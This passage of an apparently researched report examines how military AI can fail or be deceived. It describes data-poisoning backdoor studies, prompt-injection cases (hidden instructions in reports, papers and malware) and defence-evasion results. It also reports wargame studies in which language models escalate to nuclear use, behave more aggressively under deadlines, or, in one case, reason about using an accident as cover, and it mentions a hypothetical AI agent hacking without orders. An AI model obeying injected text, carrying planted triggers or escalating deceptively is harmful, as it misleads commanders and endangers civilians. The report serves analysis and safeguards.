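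Laboratory researchers have made smaller changes that exploit how a particular model recognises objects. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread it in 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier. An enemy would normally lack this unless it captured the software or could test many variations on it. Distance, weather and viewing angle would also make the trick harder to repeat against a drone or a satellite.

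The closest known case in war is a cruder one, in which Russia covered the wings of some bombers with car tyres. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft, but she gave no figures. A person who looks at such an image sees an aircraft with tyres on it, so looking at the original picture is a good check on this kind of deception, but a reviewer who receives only a label and a score can't do that.

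Missed objects are much harder to notice, because someone has to search what the software discarded. In the earlier example with 10,000 vehicles, the detector raised no alert for 9,415, including ten launchers. A reviewer who examined 500 of these at random would have only about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher.

### Contaminated data

An enemy who can alter the data a model learns from may control its mistakes before anyone uses it. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much contaminated text this takes. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned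 from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

Adding more clean data therefore may not dilute the contamination. But gibberish is an easy effect to produce and notice. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a much larger model ignore one type of tank, or that the effect would survive all of companies' later training.

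In a medical study published the same year in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The model then gave more harmful answers but scored as well as an uncontaminated one on standard medical tests, so a reviewer who checked only the scores would have approved it. Comparing the model's statements with a separate database of medical facts caught 92 per cent of the harmful content. Armies have less to compare a model's statements with, because no reference work lists the current positions of enemy brigades.

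Outside the laboratory, a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network is already publishing text that AI systems may absorb. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. When Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots that year, only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent cited the network. The two teams asked different questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

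Alyukov's team found that chatbots cited the network mostly on subjects that reliable sources had published little about. This is reassuring for a general reader but less so for an intelligence officer, who may well ask about a village or a military unit that no newspaper has covered.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that deception and social media can skew the data behind military systems too. There is no public evidence that anyone has contaminated a military model's training data. The secrecy that slows retraining also offers some protection, because an enemy can't easily add images to a classified collection. But military language tools often use commercial models trained on the open internet.

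An enemy can use decoys to contaminate training data without having access to it. If staff never learn that a launcher they destroyed was made of wood, they may file its image as a confirmed launcher, and the next model will be trained on it. Databases can also contain errors that no enemy caused, such as the outdated record of the Minab school. In either case, a reviewer should check where a label came from and when it was made, because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

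### Instructions hidden in documents

Some military systems use material that anyone can write. *Raven Sentry* describes an American system in Afghanistan that used news reports and social media posts, among other sources, to predict where insurgents might attack. An enemy could mislead such a system with false reports. A language model has a further weakness. It receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction.

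If a staff asks a model to summarise 50 reports and one contains a hidden instruction to leave out a certain bridge, the summary may omit the bridge and still read well. According to CSIS, some of Maven's language-model tools work on documents that users upload, and others can use detections from another company's AI. An error in one system can therefore become part of a fluent answer from another.

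Developers test their models for this weakness, and Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In one set of tests, a single attempt at a hidden instruction succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6 per cent of cases, and at least one of 100 in 63 per cent. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, so the model must have consistently resisted some kinds of attack. Newer models may do better, but an enemy who can publish many documents can make many attempts.

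Separate protective software has not solved the problem either. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and similar attacks. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. An enemy may not be able to adapt its attacks to a classified system, because it can't see how the system responds.

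People have tried hidden instructions outside laboratories, though not in any publicly known military operation. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden text instructing AI reviewers to praise them. The month before, the security company Check Point described malware containing an instruction for any AI examining it to report that it was harmless. The two models Check Point tested did not follow the instruction.

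A reviewer can check a file for text that isn't visible on the page, or run the summary again without a suspicious document and compare the results. If a whole subject disappears from the summary when one document is included, someone should read that document. These checks are practical only for a few documents at a time.

### Comparing independent sensors

The usual counterargument is that an enemy has to fool several sensors at once. A wooden launcher may look real on camera but lack an engine's heat, and a false text report can't put vehicles on a radar screen. Pierson writes that the military must validate a model's output across sensors, conditions and time before using it for targeting.

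In June 2021, the public system through which ships broadcast their positions falsely showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, about 300 kilometres away, so anyone who compared the tracks with the webcams could tell that the tracks were false.

The gain depends on how a staff combines the sensors. Suppose each of two sensors recognises 90 per cent of real launchers but also mistakes 20 per cent of decoys for real launchers, and their errors are independent.

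| Rule | Real launchers accepted | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Either is enough | 99% | 36% |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the number of accepted decoys by four-fifths, but the staff then misses 19 per cent of the launchers instead of 10 per cent. The requirement makes sense before a strike that could kill civilians. For a warning of incoming missiles, where a miss may be fatal, a staff might prefer to act on a detection by either sensor alone. An enemy who knows that both sensors must agree can also hide a launcher by defeating just one of them.

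The figures in the table hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. If half of the decoys that fool one sensor also fool the other, the two together accept 10 per cent of decoys instead of 4 per cent. This can happen when a decoy gives off heat and reflects radar as well as looking right, or when developers trained the models for both sensors on labels from the same faulty database. Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS, but it is hard to tell from that number how many would be wrong for the same reason.

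Comparing sensors also takes time and requires a second sensor to be available. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imaginary military camp where a wide-area sensor detects a fast vehicle and a group of people nearby. The officer on duty can postpone a decision to get more information, and learns that the people are children playing. If a vehicle had been racing towards the gate and the only other camera had been following it, the officer might have had to decide about the children based on the label "group of people".

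## Crisis decisions between governments

In a nuclear crisis, the last person to check a warning may be a head of government who has little time and no chance to examine the evidence. The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. A missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take only 10 to 15. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

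The leader has only one warning to review, so any overload happens lower down, among the officers who turn sensor data into that warning, which may be a single sentence by the time it reaches the leader. Waiting on a true warning may allow the attack to destroy the weapons and communications needed to respond, but acting on a false one starts a nuclear war. The staff who approved the Minab strike had no such deadline, because the United States had chosen the day of the attack.

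The leader on the other side faces the same choice, so each may see the other's faster systems as a reason to decide sooner, even if both bought theirs to avoid mistakes.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where Soviet officers used a new satellite system called Oko to watch for American missile launches. A siren sounded, and the system reported one launch from the United States, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

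Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real; he couldn't launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm, though in later interviews he described the decision as a 50–50 guess.

He doubted the warning partly because his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, not five. He also thought the system had entered service before it was ready, and the operators watching the satellite's images couldn't see any missile exhaust. Ground radars showed nothing either, but this meant little at first because any missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm.

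A rough calculation shows how much the number of missiles mattered. Suppose the system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year. On a night when the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, an alarm has a 27 per cent chance of being real. Now suppose that only one in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that this alarm is real falls to 0.7 per cent. These inputs are guesses, and Petrov had no such figures.

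His reasoning would have failed in another false alarm. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. The screens showed as many missiles as officers would have expected in a real attack. The officers recognised the mistake by checking the satellite and radar data directly.

Accounts differ on how close Petrov's alarm came to causing a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a single warning system could not have triggered a launch, because the Soviet command also required confirmation from other systems. The radars would eventually have contradicted the satellite. But if Petrov had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had to wait for the radar data while their officers were telling them that missiles were on the way.

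#### What an AI summary might have changed

An AI summary could have put the clues in one place by listing the system's earlier faults, comparing the warning with what Soviet intelligence knew about US forces that night, and calculating where the sun stood relative to the satellite. But someone would have had to realise beforehand that the sun mattered. Developers would also have to train the model on simulations and people's ideas of what a nuclear attack would look like, because no model has learned from a real one.

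An AI summary could also have hidden the reasons for doubt. "Five missiles launched, reliability high" accurately summarises what the system reported, but omits that the operators saw no exhaust. A summary might also present the five launches as five pieces of evidence, although one satellite had reported all of them. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, but a leader who received only such a summary would have had little to go on except the reliability rating.

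### How speed could turn a crisis into a war

If AI lets one country find targets and decide faster, its rival may fear losing its weapons before it can use them. The rival may then speed up its own decisions, perhaps by letting software take some actions without human approval. If either side's system makes a mistake, the two sides may respond to each other several times before a leader understands what is happening.

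This argument assumes that AI speeds up governments' decisions. There is good evidence for this in conventional war, where planning tools and Maven have shortened staff work, but much less for nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although the Pentagon is using AI in the cyber defence of nuclear command systems. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences have written that AI and other technologies could cut the US nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their figure is a projection, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) relays from a New York Times investigation.

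A faster American decision would shorten the time before the launch, when China might notice preparations and move its own weapons, but it wouldn't change the missiles' flight time. If the two researchers are right, China could lose between 13.5 and 28.5 minutes.

The argument also assumes that the rival feels threatened, and the evidence for this is stronger. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found growing concern that AI could help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. China has about 620 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 62, but if better targeting raised that to 98 per cent, about 12 would be left. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed warheads, so either would still have 36 after losing 98 per cent. China therefore has more to fear than either of them from a small gain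 in accuracy.

But these are researchers' fears, and La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the investigation doesn't show AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. Xi Jinping began expanding the arsenal about a decade ago, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of the same investigation, so AI can't be the original reason for the expansion. Fear of a first strike also doesn't always lead to rushed decisions. In July 2026 China tested a long-range submarine-launched missile, and a leader whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning is true.

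#### When the responses outrun the leaders

Escalation depends on how strongly each side responds as well as how quickly. Suppose leaders need 30 minutes to understand a clash and intervene. In that time, the two sides will exchange three responses if they respond every ten minutes, and 30 if they respond every minute.

| | After 3 responses | After 30 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Each response 10% stronger than the last | 1.3 times the original force | 17 times |
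| Each response 10% weaker than the last | 0.73 times | 0.04 times |

Faster systems speed up both escalation and de-escalation. They are dangerous if each side tends to respond with more force than it received.

In a similar case in financial markets, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, but two hostile armed forces have no shared exchange that could pause them both.

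There is no publicly known case of AI systems escalating a conflict between countries in this way. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's military wants AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But he also says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

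### Language models in wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested whether language models tend to answer force with more force. They had eight AI agents run invented countries for 14 turns, choosing each turn from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic.

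In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. They then asked language models to play the same teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

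Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems. The studies did show later researchers what they needed to test.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was told.

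| Share of its games in which a model reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last row. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

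Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games without a deadline (17 per cent) and in all eight games with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then struck on the last turn. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more cautious than it was. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios themselves.

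The models tended to answer force with force. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Claude even reasoned that an accident of its own might provide cover for deliberate nuclear signalling.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In 1962, by contrast, Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and John F. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey. If a president's staff asked models like these for options in a similar crisis, the list might not include such a bargain. An adviser could ask for one, but only after noticing that it was missing.

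#### The newest test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese companies on 151 short scenarios written by experts. About half concerned escalation, and the rest dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences about threats to that country's survival, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

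In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini had the highest share of answers that chose no escalation (58 per cent), but also the highest share that chose nuclear use (1.9 per cent). A model can therefore look cautious on average and still occasionally give the most extreme advice.

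All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. This is less random than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer to each question 84 or 85 per cent of the time would produce the same figure. But if every question were that stable, at least four answers would agree on about 83 per cent of the questions, and the real figure was 67 per cent. Some questions must therefore get much less stable answers than others, and a leader who asked a question only once wouldn't know whether its answer was stable.

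Choices also varied by country, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The test results don't show whether this was a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training text. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

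The benchmark has no right answers, and its escalation options don't include negotiation. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, but the team has released the questions and answers for others to check.

#### What this says about real leaders

These simulations are better evidence about the advice AI might give than about how leaders would act. A model playing a president has no family in the capital and no generals who might object, and it can't be afraid. Payne's players also had to win or lose, whereas both sides in a real crisis may count survival as a success. None of the four studies gave human leaders AI advice and measured whether they escalated more than leaders without it. That experiment would be the most useful, because people in other tests often followed a machine's advice.

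The results weaken the assumption that a model trained to be polite and careful will give cautious advice in a crisis. They also show that one test isn't enough, because a deadline, a different country or asking the same question again can change the answer.

### How AI could give leaders more time

AI may also slow a crisis down by shortening the analysts' work, which leaves leaders more time to decide. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) starts from the premise that warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

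Suppose it takes two minutes to detect a launch, eight to analyse it and reach the leader, and five to send and carry out an order before the missiles arrive. Now suppose AI cuts the eight minutes to two.

| Missile's flight time | Leader's time without AI | Leader's time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 18 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 12 minutes | None | 3 minutes |

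If the flight time is 18 minutes, AI triples the leader's time to think. If it is 12 minutes, the leader would have no time to think without AI and three minutes with it, and a single delay could use up those three minutes.

AI could also reduce false alarms. If it cut them from one a year to one in ten years, an alarm on the crisis night in the earlier example would have a 79 per cent chance of being real instead of 27 per cent. Leaders would face a tenth as many false alarms but have more reason to believe each one. They would be safer overall unless they became more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm. Nobody can measure the rate of such rare errors in advance with much confidence, so a government might wrongly believe its system had become this reliable.

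The extra time helps only if leaders get it. A government could instead use faster analysis to demand a faster decision, as commanders did when software made it possible to prepare 1,000 targets for one day. Leaders are more likely to get that time if their country's weapons can survive a first strike, they don't plan to launch on a warning alone, and the system shows them which sensors disagree. Escalation is more likely if weapons are vulnerable, flight times are short, or software can respond to an attack without approval. It is also more likely if each government believes the other would strike first, because each will then more readily believe a false warning.

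### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

The 2024 agreement covers the decision to launch but not the warnings and advice that lead to it. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch. If a false summary had persuaded Petrov's superiors to recommend a launch in 1983, humans would still have had full control of the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control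 into operational safeguards. One might be a rule that no warning counts as confirmed until two different types of sensor have detected the attack. No official talks on the subject have followed the 2024 agreement, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while China uses "AI". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks had taken place that month as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, are economic officials who do not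 run missile warning systems.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely use of the planned US-China channel is to report an AI agent that has broken into the other country's computers without being ordered to. The country under attack might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate operation. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

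Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a narrower agreement that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. Both would allow a person to approve an AI recommendation after a few seconds.

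No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A joint declaration with Vladimir Putin on the same day promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders did not mention AI's role in nuclear weapons. Public accounts also do not make clear whether the conversation in Shenzhen was the AI exchange the two governments had promised for November.

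## Rules and measures for effective human review

Most rules on military AI, like the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, require a person to decide but don't require that the person have enough time or evidence to find a mistake. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Both statements could be true even if nobody properly checked the AI's recommendations.

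### The duty to take precautions

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, including those in which staff use an AI system such as Maven to find the target. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

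"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A missile crew with one minute to decide can do less than a planner with a week. AI could make this duty stricter, because a commander can hardly call it impracticable to compare every target with a recent image if the available software can do it in an hour. A commander who sets the number of targets at 1,000 a day has a weak excuse in saying that nobody can check that many in depth. No international court has ruled on how thoroughly an officer must check an AI recommendation. According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

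### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't fix a level because the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

The directive also doesn't cover software that only gives advice. If Maven recommends a building and an officer orders a missile strike on it, a person has selected the target, so the strike complies with the directive even if the officer spent three seconds on the decision.

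The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have the same limit. They concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

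About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement that kept a binding instrument possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Even a binding treaty would probably not cover Maven or Gospel as long as a person approved each strike.

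The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision support systems and says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But it is voluntary and sets no test of whether the training works.

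Congress may close part of the gap for US forces. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* compares six Senate bills with both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate draft covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require that commanders be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, and that staff learn to question and override the software's output. The House draft would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports or materially influences decisions on force, including planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls that a "big change".

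| Rule | Status | Covers decision support? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Yes | Everything feasible to verify the target |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on US forces | No | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Training to reduce automation bias |
| UN talks | No instrument yet | No | Undecided |
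| Senate draft for 2027 | Not yet law | Yes, if used in targeting | Power to supervise and stop; training to question outputs |
| House draft for 2027 | Not yet law | Yes, including planning | A revised directive on responsibility, testing and records |

The two chambers still have to agree on a common text, which usually passes in December or January. Just Security notes that the proposals don't specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs and don't address the pace of operations. An officer with hundreds of recommendations to approve in a day could therefore meet most of the proposals' requirements.

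### Pentagon policy in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI. It created a board that can waive internal requirements not mandated by law. In September three Democratic senators criticised the department for treating governance as an obstacle, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They asked inspectors general to investigate the Minab strike and an aborted operation at sea that reportedly relied on intelligence invented by AI. The material they released does not establish that AI caused either failure.

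The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have slowed things down. In May the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on how well the department was carrying out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the department had made progress until 2025, for instance by setting up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After officials proposed major changes in February 2025, meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and some funding ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) quotes the report's conclusion that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

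Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Just Security goes further than the inspector general and says the Pentagon is violating the law. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026).

On 16 September, members of the House of Representatives heard testimony on human control of military AI at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a company that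 sells it software. The commission can't pass laws itself.

### Limiting the number of targets

A staff could stop nominating targets faster than its reviewers can check them. The daily limit would be

N = nhu/t,

where n is the number of reviewers, h the hours each one works, u the share of that time they can be busy, and t the hours one review takes. With 20 reviewers on twelve-hour shifts, busy 70 per cent of the time and spending 15 minutes on each target, the limit is 20 × 12 × 0.7/0.25 = 672 targets a day. The 70 per cent comes from the experiment with Navy missile operators, and it leaves some spare time so that queues don't build up.

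With a limit of 672 targets a day, a staff of 20 would need a day and a half to review a list of 1,000. A commander who wanted it done in one day would need 30 reviewers. The watchdog group Airwars, cited by Just Security, counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days in Iran and called the pace "near unprecedented". That averages 425 a day, so if one staff of 20 had reviewed them all, the limit would have slowed targeting only on the busiest days.

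The limit guarantees reviewers time, but a reviewer who has 15 minutes may still click "accept" after 20 seconds without giving the decision much attention. The arithmetic and the simulator experiments support a limit, but no armed force has published a trial of one.

### Blocking strikes on old records

According to CNN's sources, commanders were able to set aside the alerts about old records before the Minab strike. Software that blocked every target until someone had compared it with a recent image would have prevented this.

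The gain from regular checks depends on how quickly places change. If 2 per cent of fixed sites change their use each year, 13 per cent of the records will be wrong after seven years without a check (1 − 0.98⁷), or about 130 in a list of 1,000. If every record has been checked within the past 90 days, at most about 0.5 per cent will be wrong, or five in 1,000, provided the last check was accurate.

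Checking each of 10,000 sites every 90 days takes about 111 checks a day. At half an hour each, that is about 56 hours of work a day, or five people on twelve-hour shifts. Checking only nominated sites takes less work overall, but concentrates it in the busiest days of a campaign.

There is some evidence from medicine that blocking an action changes users' behaviour. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Brian Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of software that blocked doctors from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Doctors gave up the second drug in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent under the usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

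An army would run a similar risk if a block protected a real missile launcher. It could let a senior commander override the block by giving a written reason, which takes longer than dismissing an alert and records who made the decision. The age limit should apply to the date of the image, not the date when someone last edited the record. Otherwise a clerk could make an old record look new by correcting its spelling.

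### Independent vetting

Civilian-protection experts provide a separate check on targets. They watch who enters and leaves a building to tell whether it is a headquarters or a school, estimate how many civilians are nearby, and may suggest a smaller bomb, as Tom Bowman explains in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026).

A second check helps more when the second reviewer assesses the target independently. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40 per cent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already approved the target and approves half of such cases without checking them, 28 per cent get past both (0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)).

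A second check may add little when the reviewer has been told what to expect. In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses checking medicine doses in an Australian children's hospital. When two nurses checked a dose, the first usually told the second what to expect, and these checks led to no fewer errors than a check by one nurse. At Minab, analysts, lawyers and commanders all worked from a file that called the site an IRGC facility, so adding another reader of that file would probably have achieved little. An independent reviewer should see the coordinates and images before the label.

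Effective review mainly requires staff. The Pentagon and its commands once had more than 150 civilian-harm experts, but only about two dozen by August 2026. A proposal that Hegseth had not yet approved would raise the number to about 70. The Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work, according to Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). An assistant could help a small team read more, but if it drew on the same database as Maven, it would repeat the same mistakes.

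### Recording a human answer first

A reviewer could look at the image and enter a judgement before the software shows its own. This stops the software's label from shaping what the reviewer sees, and makes every disagreement between the two visible.

In the earlier example, an officer was right 70 per cent of the time, a machine was right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated. If they are choosing between "friendly" and "enemy", they disagree in 34 per cent of cases. When they agree, they are right 95 per cent of the time. A staff could send the disagreements to a third person, who would check 340 of every 1,000 cases. The 30 cases in which the officer and the machine are both wrong would still go through.

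In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, including having them give their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did. Participants disliked the methods that worked best, so busy officers might look for ways around them.

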